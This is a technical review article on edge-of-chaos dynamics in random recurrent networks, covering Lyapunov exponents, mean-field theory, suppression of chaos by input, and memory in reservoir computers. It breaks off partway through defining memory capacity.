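# Edge-of-chaos dynamics in recurrent networks, reservoir computing and deep network initialization

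## Order, chaos and the boundary between them

The edge of chaos is the boundary between dynamics in which small disturbances die out and dynamics in which they grow. Much of the work on it concerns large networks of simple units, artificial or biological, in which each unit sums its inputs and turns the sum into an output.

Machine learning engineers and theorists report that random networks process their inputs best near the boundary between order and chaos, and that deep networks train best when their starting weights put them there. *Optimal Machine Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos* (2019) claims a proof that information processing peaks at the boundary in generic nonlinear systems. Some neuroscientists hold that the brains of awake people also operate near the edge of chaos and move away from it when consciousness is lost. Toker, Pappas and colleagues (2022) connect the two claims in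 *Consciousness is supported by near-critical slow cortical electrodynamics*. They place the waking cortex near this edge and cite deep networks as systems that process information best at it.

Criticality may be one property or several that share a name. *Convergent Discovery of Critical Phenomena Mathematics Across Disciplines* (2026) leans towards one property, and treats work in machine learning and neuroscience as largely independent discoveries of the same mathematics. But the same mathematics can describe quite different things. Mora and Bialek (2010), in *Are biological systems poised at criticality?*, suggested that much of the earlier work on living systems had remained metaphorical. *25 years of criticality in neuroscience* (2019) acknowledges that the field has no strict definition of "criticality" and uses the word for several concepts whose relation is unclear. Deciding whether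 these are one property requires defining a few terms.

### States, disturbances and exponents

The state of a network is the list of its units' activity values at one moment. The state of a thousand-unit network is a point in a thousand-dimensional space, and the path this point follows as the activity changes is the network's trajectory. A disturbance is a small change to the state. One can follow its effect by running two identical copies of the network, disturbing one of them, and tracking the distance between their trajectories.

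Suppose the disturbance starts at 0.001 and each step multiplies it by a fixed factor:

| Steps | Factor 0.9 | Factor 1.0 | Factor 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.00035 | 0.001 | 0.0026 |
| 25 | 0.000072 | 0.001 | 0.011 |
| 50 | 0.0000052 | 0.001 | 0.12 |

The factors 0.9 and 1.1 look much alike over a single step. After 50 steps the two disturbances differ more than 20,000-fold.

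The Lyapunov exponent is the long-run average of the logarithm of this factor. For the three columns it is −0.105, 0 and +0.095 per step. A negative exponent puts a system in the ordered phase, where disturbances shrink, and a positive one in the chaotic phase, where they grow. The edge of chaos lies where the exponent passes through zero. (The names are conventional. Toker and colleagues point out that by the physicist's criterion, which ties order to a broken symmetry, chaos is the ordered side.)

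In a real network the factor depends on the direction of the disturbance and changes from moment to moment. The Jacobian takes care of both. It is the matrix of derivatives that gives the effect of a small change in each unit on every other unit. In the standard model of a random network, which Engelken, Wolf and Abbott (2020), in *Lyapunov spectra of chaotic recurrent neural networks*, analyse in detail, the summed input $h_i$ to unit $i$ follows

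$$\tau \frac{dh_i}{dt} = -h_i + \sum_j J_{ij} \tanh(h_j),$$

where $\tau$ is the unit's response time and $J_{ij}$ the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The Jacobian has −1 along its diagonal, because each unit's activity decays by itself, and elsewhere $J_{ij}$ times the slope of the tanh curve at the present value of $h_j$. That slope is 1 when a unit is at rest and close to 0 when strong input has pushed the unit onto the flat part of the curve, so a saturated unit transmits almost nothing of a disturbance. The Jacobian therefore changes as the state moves, and the fate of a disturbance depends on the product of all the Jacobians along the trajectory. A network of N units has N Lyapunov exponents. The largest decides whether the network is chaotic, since almost any disturbance has some component in the fastest-growing direction, and that component soon dominates.

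A simple way to measure the largest Lyapunov exponent in simulations is to run two copies of the network from states a tiny distance apart. After each step, the logarithm of the factor by which the distance has changed is recorded, and the second copy is pulled back to the original distance from the first. The average of these logarithms, divided by the length of a step, converges to the largest exponent. *Dynamics of random recurrent neural networks* (Mato, Rigatuso and Torroba, 2026) uses this method among others.

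Pulling the copy back matters because a disturbance cannot grow forever in a system with bounded activity. For example, if a single unit has present value x and next value tanh(1.1x), a disturbance near rest grows by 10% per step, as in the right-hand column of the table. But the unit then settles at about 0.50, where the derivative is only 0.82, so further disturbances shrink and the exponent is about −0.20. An unstable resting state is therefore not enough for chaos, which requires growth that persists while the activity stays bounded. In large random networks, according to Engelken and colleagues, chaos emerges from the interaction of many unstable patterns of activity.

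### Phase transitions and critical points

The concept of a critical point comes from the physics of phase transitions and is stronger than that of the edge of chaos, though much of the literature treats the two terms as synonyms.

A phase transition is a change in the large-scale behaviour of a system with very many parts, caused by a slight change in some condition. The condition is called the control parameter, and the quantity that measures the change in behaviour is called the order parameter. For a magnet, these are temperature and overall magnetization. As the magnet cools past a critical temperature, its microscopic magnetic moments begin to line up, and the magnetization rises continuously from zero. Critical points occur at continuous transitions like this one, rather than at abrupt transitions, where the order parameter jumps.

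At a critical point, the parts of a system become correlated across its whole extent, whatever its size. *Colloquium* (Muñoz, 2017), a review of criticality in living systems, gives the example of carbon dioxide. It turns cloudy at its critical point because its density fluctuates on all length scales at once and scatters light of many wavelengths.

Recovery from disturbances also becomes very slow, and Muñoz shows why with a toy model of spreading activity, the contact process. Active units switch off at rate 1, and each active unit tries to switch on another at rate $r$. If every unit connects to every other, the active fraction $\rho$ obeys

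$$\frac{d\rho}{dt} = (r-1)\rho - r\rho^2.$$

Here $r$ is the control parameter and the steady value of $\rho$ is the order parameter. Below $r = 1$ all activity dies out. Above it, a fraction $1 - 1/r$ of the units stays active, which is about 1% at $r = 1.01$ and 9% at $r = 1.1$. Below $r = 1$, activity fades over a time $1/(1-r)$, which is 10 time units at $r = 0.9$ and 100 at $r = 0.99$. At $r = 1$ this time is infinite, and activity falls off only as $1/t$. The response to a weak, steady stimulus diverges in the same way as $r$ approaches 1.

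The first column of the table behaves similarly. A disturbance fades over roughly 10 steps with a factor of 0.9 and roughly 100 with a factor of 0.99, so an exponent near zero can suggest a critical point. However, a critical point need not be a boundary between order and chaos. In the equation for the contact process, the exponent is zero at the critical point, $r = 1$, and negative on both sides, because disturbances shrink around the steady active state as well as the silent one. This phase transition separates silence from sustained activity, and neither phase is chaotic.

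A largest Lyapunov exponent of zero does not imply criticality either. A single unit that copies its own value forever has an exponent of exactly zero, but there are no other units for it to be correlated with. A steady rhythm is a more realistic example. Muñoz describes the hair cells of the inner ear with an equation for an oscillator with one control parameter, $a$. Oscillations die away when $a$ is negative and settle into a cycle of size $\sqrt{a}$ when it is positive. If the cycling oscillator is pushed off its cycle, it returns, but if it is pushed along the cycle, it stays early or late by the same amount. Its largest exponent is therefore zero for every positive $a$, although the only critical point is at $a = 0$. Toker and colleagues equate a largest exponent of zero with edge-of-chaos criticality, which would be wrong for an oscillator like this.

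### Networks with and without input

An autonomous network evolves from its starting state without further input, while a driven network continually receives a changing signal. The difference matters because brains are always driven, but much of the classical theory is about autonomous networks.

Two copies of a driven network could drift apart merely because their inputs differ, so both receive the same input and differ only in their starting states. The largest Lyapunov exponent measured this way is the driven exponent. If it is negative, the copies converge, and the input alone eventually determines the network's state.

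*Optimal sequence memory in driven random networks* (Schuecker, Goedeke and Helias, 2017) examines how random, rapidly fluctuating input affects the transition to chaos. In a large random network without input, activity passes from silence into chaos at a critical connection strength. At that point the largest Lyapunov exponent reaches zero, which marks the edge of chaos, and the correlation time, over which activity continues to resemble its own past, becomes infinite, which marks a critical point. When every unit receives the fluctuating input, the exponent still crosses zero as the connections grow stronger, but the correlation time only rises to a modest peak and then falls. This is the clearest evidence that a zero exponent does not by itself establish a critical point, because it comes from the same model that led researchers to equate the edge of chaos with a critical point.

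Mato and colleagues extended the analysis beyond white noise, which has no memory from one instant to the next. They found that noise with any finite memory also cuts off the divergence. For weak noise, the longest correlation time falls as one over the square root of the noise strength, so quadrupling the noise strength halves the correlation time. Input that differs from unit to unit but stays constant in time leaves the divergence intact, so the input must vary in time to remove it. The theory holds for infinitely large networks, and simulations support it, though with appreciable deviations at the sizes simulated.

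Both papers also describe a regime in which a driven network is unstable at each moment but stable in the long run. For example, if a disturbance is multiplied by 1.3 and 0.7 on alternate steps, it grows on half of the steps and the average factor is 1, but each pair of steps multiplies it by 0.91. After 50 steps, a disturbance of 0.001 shrinks to about 0.0001. Momentary instability therefore does not show that a network is chaotic.

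Muñoz adds that finite systems and externally driven systems have no true critical point, so researchers look instead for a peak in a quantity that would diverge in the ideal case. They can therefore claim only that a real brain or artificial network is near a critical point.

### Recurrent and feedforward networks

The networks so far have been recurrent, meaning that their connections form loops through which a unit's activity can influence it later. In a feedforward network, signals pass once through a series of layers, so layers play the role of time steps. A disturbance is a small difference between two inputs, which can grow or shrink as it passes through the layers. The Jacobian links one layer to the next, and the table applies with 50 layers in place of 50 steps.

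Engelken and colleagues note that a recurrent network unrolled in time, with a fresh copy for each step, is equivalent to an infinitely deep feedforward network whose layers all have the same weights. The boundary matters in practice because training adjusts weights by sending error signals backwards through the product of the Jacobians, and these signals vanish or explode if the product shrinks or grows exponentially. Starting near the edge of chaos should avoid both problems. However, an ordinary deep network has different weights in every layer and a finite number of layers to average over. It also normally receives its input only once, at the first layer, so the input acts more like a starting state than a continuing drive.

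### The claim about conscious brains

Some neuroscientists claim that the electrical activity of the cortex stays near a critical point while a person is conscious and departs from it in deep sleep, under general anaesthesia and in disorders of consciousness such as coma. *From structure to experience* states that a large shift to either side of this point diminishes consciousness. Toker and colleagues make the claim specifically about slow cortical oscillations and identify the critical point as the edge of chaos. *Response function as a quantitative measure of consciousness in brain dynamics* (2025) cites random recurrent networks, whose response to perturbation peaks at the edge of chaos, in support of this view. Proponents disagree about which side of the critical point the brain moves to when consciousness is lost. The cortical model of Toker and colleagues places anaesthesia on the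 chaotic side, while *The dynamics of neural codes in biological and artificial neural networks* (2024) cites recordings by Alonso and colleagues in which anaesthesia made the brain's dynamics more stable.

Whether artificial networks share this property depends on the answers to five questions.

- Which transition is it? Networks can pass from order to chaos, from silence to sustained activity, or from independent firing to synchrony, and the transitions need not fall together: Kanders, Lorimer and colleagues (2017), in *Robust transformations of firing patterns for neural networks*, found an avalanche critical point, the one associated with bursts of activity of all sizes, but no edge of chaos at the same place.
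- In which variable? Theorists compute exponents from the activity of every unit. An electrode on the cortex records a sum over a great many neurons, and a sum can look steady while its parts fluctuate chaotically.
- Over real time or over layers? Disturbances in a brain or a recurrent network unfold over time, whereas in a feedforward network they grow or shrink with depth.
- With or without input? Fluctuating input can leave the zero of the exponent in place and remove the long correlation times, so an autonomous network and a driven one may both sit at exponent zero and have little else in common.
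- What keeps the system there? An engineer can choose the connection strengths once, before training. A brain would need some continuing process, such as the feedback that Muñoz describes in models of self-organized criticality, where high activity lowers the control parameter and a slow build-up raises it again.

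## Chaos in random recurrent networks and its suppression by input

Sompolinsky, Crisanti and Sommers (1988), in *Chaos in random neural networks*, solved the standard model of a random recurrent network in the limit of infinitely many units. They found that the gain alone determines whether the network is in a stationary or a chaotic phase. Most later theories of driven networks add input to this model.

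### Why silence becomes unstable

The model uses the rate equation given earlier, in which each unit's summed input $h_i$ decays over a time $\tau$ and receives $J_{ij}\tanh(h_j)$ from every other unit. The connection strengths $J_{ij}$ are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, where $g$ is the gain and $N$ the number of units. About half of the connections therefore excite and half inhibit, and the connection from one unit to another is independent of the connection back. The variances of $N$ independent terms add, so dividing each connection's variance by $N$ keeps the total input to a unit the same size as the network grows.

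If every $h_i$ is zero, no unit receives input and the network stays silent. Near this resting state the slope of tanh is 1, so a small disturbance depends only on the connection matrix and the decay of each unit. Each eigenvalue of the matrix corresponds to a pattern of activity that grows or shrinks at a rate equal to the eigenvalue's real part minus 1, in units of $1/\tau$. According to the circular law of random matrix theory, the eigenvalues of a large matrix of this kind fill a disc of radius $g$ around zero in the complex plane. The fastest pattern therefore grows at rate $g-1$, so small disturbances die out when $g < 1$ and the silent state is unstable when $g > 1$.

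Many patterns become unstable almost together as $g$ rises above 1. In a network of 1,000 units, about 16 eigenvalues have a real part above 1 at $g = 1.1$, and about 110 do at $g = 1.5$. But the eigenvalues describe the dynamics only near the silent state, so they don't determine whether the activity ends up frozen, periodic or chaotic once the units saturate.

### The mean-field solution

Mean-field theory settles this by following a single unit. The input that unit $i$ receives from the rest of the network, $\eta(t) = \sum_j J_{ij}\tanh(h_j)$, is a sum of very many small and almost independent terms, so in a large network it behaves like Gaussian noise. Its mean is zero because the connections average to zero. What remains to be found is how strongly the noise at one moment correlates with the noise a lag $s$ later. With time in units of $\tau$, the $N$ coupled equations reduce to

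$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -h + \eta(t), \qquad \langle \eta(t)\,\eta(t+s)\rangle = g^2\,\langle \tanh h(t)\,\tanh h(t+s)\rangle,$$

where the angle brackets stand for an average over units and time. The second equation closes the argument. The noise drives the unit, but it also consists of the outputs of other units just like it. The correlations of those outputs, multiplied by $g^2$, must therefore reproduce the correlations of the noise.

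The only unknown is now a function $c(s)$, the correlation of $h$ with itself at lag $s$. Its value at zero lag, $c(0)$, is the variance of the activity. Since $h$ is Gaussian, $c(s)$ and $c(0)$ together determine the correlation $C$ of the tanh outputs, and the two equations combine into

$$\frac{d^2c}{ds^2} = c - g^2\,C = -\frac{dV}{dc}.$$

This has the form of Newton's law for a particle at position $c$ in a potential $V$, with lag in place of time. For $g$ below 1, the only acceptable solution has the particle at rest at zero, which means the network is silent. For $g$ above 1, the potential has a hilltop at zero with a valley beside it. The particle starts at rest at $c(0)$, on the far side of the valley, then rolls down and climbs the hill. If it starts at exactly the height of the hilltop, it approaches the top ever more slowly and never rolls back. The correlation then fades to zero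 with increasing lag, so the activity gradually loses all resemblance to its past. Requiring the two heights to be equal also determines $c(0)$.

A particle released lower down would roll back and forth, a solution that corresponds to periodic activity. One placed at the bottom of the valley would stay there, which corresponds to frozen activity. According to Engelken and colleagues, Sompolinsky and colleagues showed that above $g = 1$ only the chaotic solution, whose correlations fade, is stable.

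Fading correlations do not prove chaos by themselves, since random noise produces them too. The proof compares two copies of the network with the same connections and slightly different starting states. Schuecker and colleagues, who rederive the result, obtain the growth of the distance between the copies from an equation with the same form as the Schrödinger equation for a quantum particle in a well:

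$$\left[-\frac{d^2}{ds^2} - V''(c(s))\right]\psi(s) = E\,\psi(s), \qquad \lambda_{\max} = -1 + \sqrt{1 - E_0}.$$

Here $E_0$ is the lowest energy for which a solution exists, and the largest Lyapunov exponent $\lambda_{\max}$ is positive whenever $E_0$ is negative. Differentiating the particle's equation of motion shows that its velocity, $dc/ds$, solves this equation with $E = 0$. The velocity passes through zero once, at zero lag, where the correlation peaks. But the lowest-energy solution of such an equation never passes through zero, so $E_0$ must be negative, and an autonomous network whose correlations fade in this way is chaotic.

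The table compares four gains, with rates per $\tau$ and times in units of $\tau$. The entries for 1.1 and 1.5 come from solving the mean-field equations numerically.

| Gain | Fastest growth near silence | Variance of activity | Largest exponent | Correlation time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1 | none (silent) |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.004 | 20 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 6 |

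The exponent is $g - 1$ below the transition. Just above it, the exponent rises only as $\tfrac{1}{2}(g-1)^2$, and the correlation time is $\sqrt{3}/(g-1)$. These two formulas hold only very close to the transition. At $g = 1.5$, the one for the exponent gives 0.125, more than double the value in the table.

A network with a gain of $g = 1.1$ is therefore chaotic but very close to the edge. If its units respond in 10 milliseconds, a disturbance takes about 2.5 seconds to grow by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), compared with 0.2 seconds at $g = 1.5$. Over a fraction of a second, the first network would be hard to tell from one exactly at the edge.

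This gentle onset depends on the shape of the tanh curve, which is steepest at rest. *Discontinuous transition to chaos in a canonical random neural network* (2024) treats the same model with other curves. If the slope at rest is a local minimum, chaos appears abruptly, with its largest exponent already well above zero. Such a network has no weakly chaotic regime next to the boundary, so tuning its gain cannot bring it gradually to the edge from the chaotic side.

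### Computing the whole spectrum

The largest Lyapunov exponent gives the rate at which a disturbance grows, but not the number of independent directions in which it can grow. Finding that number requires all $N$ exponents, which together form the Lyapunov spectrum. Engelken and colleagues compute this spectrum from the model's equations.

They run the network until its starting state no longer matters. They then take $N$ orthonormal vectors, each representing an infinitesimal disturbance, and multiply them at every time step by the Jacobian at the network's current state. Without a correction, all the vectors would soon point in nearly the same direction, and rounding errors would prevent accurate estimates of the smaller exponents.

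The procedure therefore periodically makes the vectors perpendicular again. It keeps the direction of the first vector, removes from the second its component along the first, from the third its components along the first two, and so on. It then records the logarithm of each vector's remaining length and resets that length to 1. The standard matrix operation for this is the QR decomposition. Each vector's logarithms, summed and divided by the total time, converge to one of the exponents, with the first vector giving the largest and the last the smallest. Engelken and colleagues checked the largest exponent by tracking a small disturbance directly in simulations.

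The spectrum yields two further measures of chaos:

- The entropy rate is the sum of the positive exponents. It measures how quickly the network pulls apart states that were at first too similar to distinguish. If these small differences carry a signal, the entropy rate is the speed at which the signal becomes readable; if they are noise, it is the speed at which noise contaminates the activity.
- The attractor dimension measures how many dimensions the long-run activity occupies. One adds up the exponents from the largest downwards and finds where the total reaches zero, interpolating if necessary. For exponents of 0.3, 0, −0.1 and −0.4, the total is 0.2 after three and reaches zero halfway through the fourth, so the dimension is 3.5. The entropy rate in this example is 0.3.

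In the final version of their study, published in 2023, Engelken and colleagues report that the shape of the spectrum does not depend on the size of the network. Doubling the network's size therefore doubles its entropy rate and attractor dimension. Physicists expect this of systems of many weakly interacting parts, but in these networks every unit connects to every other.

The attractor dimension is still small. In the standard model it peaks at less than 10% of the number of units, so the activity of 1,000 chaotic units occupies fewer than 100 dimensions. Such a low dimension is surprising because the correlations between pairs of units vanish in large networks. The most unstable direction, however, effectively involves about a third of the units.

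Far above the transition, the largest Lyapunov exponent keeps growing roughly as the logarithm of the gain $g$, but more units saturate and fewer directions remain unstable. The attractor dimension therefore declines, and the simulations suggest that the entropy rate eventually does too. Principal component analysis, the usual way of estimating dimension from recorded activity, misses this decline because its estimate levels off. The estimate also depends on whether one analyses the units' inputs or their outputs.

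The treatment of time also affects these measures. Engelken and colleagues found a much higher dimension and entropy rate, but only a moderate change in the largest exponent, in a network that updates in discrete steps with no gradual decay from one step to the next. Two networks can therefore have similar largest exponents but very different amounts of chaos.

### Heavy-tailed connections

With Gaussian connections, no single connection matters much. Measurements in mammalian cortex and hippocampus and in the fruit fly brain suggest a different distribution, in which a few synapses are much stronger than the rest. In *Slow Transition to Low-Dimensional Chaos in Heavy-Tailed Recurrent Neural Networks*, Xie, Mihalas and Kuśmierz (2025) studied discrete-time random networks with such connections, drawn from a family of distributions with a parameter α. The distribution is Gaussian at α = 2.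 For smaller α, the probability of a connection stronger than $x$ falls only as $x^{-\alpha}$ when $x$ is large.

The circular law fails for such matrices. In an infinite network the eigenvalues are unbounded, so silence is unstable at any gain, and mean-field theory had therefore predicted that tanh networks of this kind are always chaotic. Xie and colleagues show that finite networks do have a transition. They calculated the critical gain for networks whose connections are redrawn at every step, which makes the mathematics tractable, and found that it falls with network size $N$ only as $1/(\ln N)^{1/\alpha}$. For α = 1, the predicted critical gain falls by only about a quarter between 1,000 and 10,000 units. In simulations with fixed connections, the transitions of individual networks were scattered around the predicted gain.

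In the simulations, which used up to 10,000 units, the largest exponent of a Gaussian network rises steeply through zero as the gain increases. The exponent rises more slowly as the tails get heavier, so the network stays near the edge of chaos over a wider range of gains. The pattern is similar when the units receive weak noise. Below α = 1, the exponent stays near zero at intermediate gains and then becomes negative again, so these networks seem to settle into stable activity rather than chaos.

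The drawback of heavy-tailed weights is a lower attractor dimension. Near the transition, a Gaussian network has many Lyapunov exponents close to zero, whereas a heavy-tailed one has only a few. The heavy-tailed network therefore has fewer slowly fading patterns to hold information in, and Xie and colleagues infer that it would need more units to match the memory of a Gaussian network. They did not test this on tasks, and their networks were untrained.

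If the brain's connection strengths have a heavy-tailed distribution, the brain may need less precise regulation to stay near the edge of chaos than Gaussian models imply. But as the previous section explained, an exponent that stays close to zero over a wide range of gains is not evidence of a critical point. Xie and colleagues also did not measure correlation times.

### Noise, local instability and memory

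Noise can suppress chaos. Molgedey, Schuchhardt and Schuster analysed this in 1992 in a network that updates in discrete steps and whose units have no memory of their own. As Schuecker and colleagues describe the result, the noise acts entirely through the Jacobian. It pushes units away from rest and onto flatter parts of the tanh curve, where they transmit less of a disturbance. Chaos then begins where

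$$g\,\sqrt{\langle \phi'(h)^2\rangle} = 1,$$

with $\phi'$ the slope of the curve. In a silent network the slope is 1 everywhere and the condition reduces to $g = 1$. If the activity has a standard deviation of 1, the root-mean-square slope is 0.68 and the threshold rises to about 1.47.

Schuecker and colleagues show that in continuous time, where units respond gradually, this condition marks only the onset of local instability, the momentary kind described earlier. Chaos requires a still higher gain. In the particle picture, the noise gives the particle an initial push towards zero, and the driven exponent reaches zero when

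$$g^2\,\langle \tanh^2 h\rangle = c(0).$$

The left side is the variance of the input a unit receives from the rest of the network, and the right side is the variance of its own activity. In a stable network, the input from other units varies less than the activity because external noise also contributes to the activity. At the onset of chaos, the two variances are equal.

Without input, both thresholds are at a gain of 1, but input can separate them widely. For noise that alone would give each unit a standard deviation of 0.35, the mean-field equations predict that local instability begins at a gain of about 1.27 and chaos at 1.48.

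Disturbances die out between these thresholds because the unstable directions keep changing. For example, if each step multiplies a disturbance by 1.3 in one direction and by 0.5 in the perpendicular direction, and the two directions swap after every step, then each step's Jacobian is unstable, but two steps multiply any disturbance by 0.65. In a large network the directions change less regularly, but fluctuating input makes them change faster, so a disturbance cannot grow for long in any of them. Input that differs between units but stays constant in time would flatten the slopes in the same way, but would not make the directions change faster.

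Schuecker and colleagues then measured the network's memory of its input in this intermediate regime. They calculated how accurately a weighted sum of some units' activities could reconstruct earlier values of one component of the input, the sum of the signals to all units. Part of this memory is trivial, because each unit briefly retains its own input. The rest comes from signals circulating through the network, and it peaks between local instability and chaos. This network memory is greater at the onset of local instability than at the onset of chaos for lags of up to about 5 response times, and the reverse is true for longer lags. Total memory falls steeply once the network becomes chaotic.

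Two opposing effects of gain produce the peak. Stronger connections transmit the signal better, but they also amplify the network's own fluctuations. These fluctuations push units onto the flat parts of their response curves and interfere with the signal in the readout.

This is good evidence that a driven network can remember best on the stable side of the edge of chaos. But the result is specific to a linear readout from a small share of the units, and it does not hold in every model. Schuecker and colleagues cite a discrete-time network, studied by Toyoizumi and Abbott, that receives a single weak input. The network's memory is equally good at every gain below 1 and declines above 1. It remembers best near the transition only if noise disturbs the readout. Reservoir computers usually run in discrete time, where local instability and chaos begin together, so tests on them cannot distinguish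 the two thresholds.

### Rhythmic input

A periodic signal can also suppress chaos. In *Stimulus-Dependent Suppression of Chaos in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Rajan, Abbott and Sompolinsky (2009) gave every unit an oscillating input with the same amplitude and frequency but a random phase, so that the inputs cancelled on average across the network. They replaced tanh with an asymmetric curve, because a neuron's firing rate can rise far above its background level but cannot fall below zero, and set the response time to 10 milliseconds.

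Without input, a network of 1,000 units with a gain of 1.5 is chaotic. A 4 Hz input of amplitude 0.04 adds an oscillation to the chaotic fluctuations. At amplitude 0.2 the fluctuations disappear and every unit repeats the same cycle exactly. The mean-field theory locates a sharp transition between these two states and agrees well with simulations of 10,000 units.

The amplitude needed to eliminate chaos depends on the input's frequency. At 20 Hz it is 0.44. At an amplitude of 0.2, chaos disappears only between 3 and 7 Hz. The most effective frequency is roughly twice the inverse of the spontaneous fluctuations' correlation time. This is unexpected, because those fluctuations have no preferred rhythm and are strongest at the lowest frequencies. A higher gain makes them larger and faster, so suppressing them requires a stronger input at a higher frequency.

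Near the onset of chaos, input weaker than the feedback within the network can still eliminate the fluctuations, so it does not work simply by overwhelming the units. As the input becomes stronger, the oscillating part of the activity grows steadily, with no visible change where the chaos ends. Averaging over many repetitions of a stimulus would preserve this oscillation but remove the evidence of chaos. Rajan and colleagues therefore recommend examining the variability of neural responses, which they predict will be lowest for stimuli of several Hz.

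### Shared input and partial input

Neighbouring neurons often receive similar signals, which the convenient assumption of random phases ignores. Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues (2022), in *Input correlations impede suppression of chaos and learning in balanced rate networks*, compared an oscillation shared by all units with oscillations of random phase. They used a balanced network, a common model of the cortex in which strong inhibition from within cancels strong excitation from outside. Each unit's output is zero when its input is below a threshold and rises in proportion to the input above that threshold. About half the units are below threshold at the onset of chaos, so the critical gain is $\sqrt{2}$ instead of 1.

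A shared signal is much less effective in such a network. When it excites all the units together, it also increases the inhibition they exert on one another, which cancels most of the signal. Inputs with random phases hardly change the total activity, so they are not cancelled in this way. In large networks, the amplitude required to suppress chaos therefore grows as $\sqrt{N}$ for shared input but levels off for independent input.

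A slow shared signal suppresses chaos by a different mechanism. It has to outweigh the constant excitation during part of each cycle and silence the whole network. Disturbances shrink at rate $1/\tau$ during the silence and grow again when activity returns, and the driven exponent is the average over both episodes. In a network of 5,000 units just above its critical gain, the signal's amplitude has to exceed the constant excitation, about 71 in the model's units, whereas an arbitrarily weak slow input with random phases is enough. The silences can never last more than half of the cycle, so no slow shared signal, however strong, can suppress the chaos if disturbances grow at rate $1/\tau$ or faster during the active half.

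Engelken, Ingrosso and colleagues found that independent input loses its advantage at very high gains, where it needs a larger amplitude than common input to suppress chaos. At moderate gains, independent input also had the advantage in a network with separate excitatory and inhibitory units. They predict that stimulating cortical neurons in unison will reduce the variability of their responses less than stimulating them independently. The difference between the two kinds of input also affects training methods that take their targets from a driven network, since learning largely fails while that network remains chaotic.

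Many input signals reach only some of a network's units. *Suppression of chaos in a partially driven recurrent neural network* (Takasu and Aoyagi, 2023) varies the proportion of units that receive input. Above a critical proportion, stronger input steadily lowers the driven exponent and can bring the network to the edge of chaos. Below it, the network stays chaotic even under very strong input. The critical proportion depends only on how chaotic the network is without input, so the density and strength of the connections affect it only by changing how chaotic the undriven network is.

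Whether a network is chaotic thus depends on its input as well as its connections. The network of Rajan and colleagues at $g = 1.5$ is chaotic without input, periodic under a 4 Hz input of amplitude 0.2, and chaotic again under a 20 Hz input of the same amplitude. A claim that a network or a brain operates near the edge of chaos therefore has to specify the input. If anaesthesia changes a brain's distance from chaos, the cause could be a change in the signals that reach the cortex as well as in the connections within it.

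## Memory and computation in reservoir computers near the boundary

Norman Packard (1988) and Christopher Langton (1990) claimed that computation in cellular automata peaks at the edge of chaos, and researchers later extended the claim to recurrent networks. A failed replication soon cast doubt on the original evidence, for reasons that also apply to networks.

### The dispute over cellular automata

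The cellular automata Packard used are rows of cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, that all update together by one fixed rule. The rule is a lookup table that gives a cell's next value from its present value and those of its three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can form 128 patterns, so the table has 128 entries.

Langton sorted cellular automaton rules by a parameter that, for two-valued cells, is the fraction of 1s in the rule table. When the fraction is close to 0, almost any starting pattern soon settles into a fixed one. As the fraction rises toward one half, the typical rule produces short cycles, then complex patterns that last a long time, and finally apparent randomness. Above one half, the sequence runs in reverse because 0 and 1 are interchangeable. Langton argued that computation requires storing information and transmitting it over long distances, and that rules near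 the transition to randomness were most likely to allow both.

His simulations measured how automata behave, but not whether they compute anything useful. Packard tested this in an experiment that Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield (1993) describe and repeat in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos*. The automaton must determine whether its starting pattern contains more 1s than 0s. If it does, every cell should end at 1, and otherwise every cell should end at 0. Packard began with random rules and improved them with a genetic algorithm, which imitates natural selection by keeping the better rules, then recombining and mutating them. After 100 generations the rules clustered at fractions of about 0.24 and 0.83. Packard had located the transition to chaos at roughly 0.25 and 0.80 by measuring how fast a difference between two patterns spreads. He concluded that selection for complex computation favours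 rules near the transition.

Mitchell and colleagues ran the experiment 30 times with populations of 100 rules and scored each generation on 300 new starting patterns of 149 cells. The rules clustered at 0.43 and 0.57, and none ended up near the transition.

The task explains most of this. It treats 0s and 1s alike, so a good rule should too. A rule whose table contains more 0s than 1s will reduce the number of 1s in some patterns where 1s have a narrow majority, which can turn the majority into a minority and lead to the wrong answer. The further the fraction of 1s in the table is from one half, the more patterns the rule gets wrong. A hand-designed rule that outperformed all the evolved ones has a fraction of exactly one half. Its behaviour is orderly, even though one half is in the middle of the region where the average rule is chaotic. Chance also contributed. Most possible tables contain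 about as many 1s as 0s, and populations drifted towards one half even when Mitchell and colleagues switched selection off.

Mitchell and colleagues could not obtain all of Packard's settings, so the origin of his two peaks remains unclear. Their result shows that the best dynamics depend on the task, and that the average behaviour at a parameter setting can be a poor guide to an individual system. It does not show that the edge of chaos is useless for computation, because a fraction near one half would suit this task in any case.

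### How a reservoir computer works

These automata receive their whole input at the start, whereas an animal has to respond to a continuing stream. Legenstein and Maass (2005), in *What makes a dynamical system computationally powerful?*, therefore doubt that results about automata carry over to brains. Two models from the early 2000s handle streams of input: Herbert Jaeger's echo state network, which has continuous-valued units, and the liquid state machine of Wolfgang Maass and colleagues, which has spiking neurons. Both are reservoir computers, and both work in the same way:

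1. Draw the connections of a recurrent network at random and rescale them to a chosen spectral radius. They never change afterwards.
2. Feed in the input signal. At each step, every unit combines the input with the previous activity of the network. A common form is $x_t = \tanh(\rho W x_{t-1} + \varepsilon W^{\text{in}} u_{t-1})$, where $x$ is the list of activities, $u$ the input, $\rho$ the strength of the recurrent connections and $\varepsilon$ the strength of the input.
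3. Discard the first thousand or so steps, in which the starting state may still matter, and record the activity after that.
4. Use linear regression to find output weights that bring a weighted sum of the activities as close as possible to a target signal.
5. Feed in new input and compare the weighted sum, called the readout, with the correct answer.

Training leaves the dynamics untouched, so researchers can vary a reservoir's distance from chaos and measure the effect on performance directly.

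The procedure works only if the reservoir's state comes to depend on the input history alone, and not on the starting state. This requirement is called the echo state property, and in practice it means that the driven exponent must be negative. If the exponent is positive, the same input can leave the reservoir in different states on different runs, so output weights that fit one run fail on the next. Practitioners often keep the spectral radius below 1, which makes the zero state stable when there is no input. But input can suppress chaos, so a driven reservoir may also have the echo state property at a larger radius.

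The usual measure of a reservoir's memory is its memory capacity. One feeds in a random series and fits a separate readout for each delay $k$, whose target is the input from $k$ steps earlier. *Ensemble Reservoir Computing for Physical Systems* (2026) gives the definition as a sum of squared correlations,

$$MC = \sum_{k} \operatorname{cor}(u_{t-k},\, \hat y_t)^2,$$

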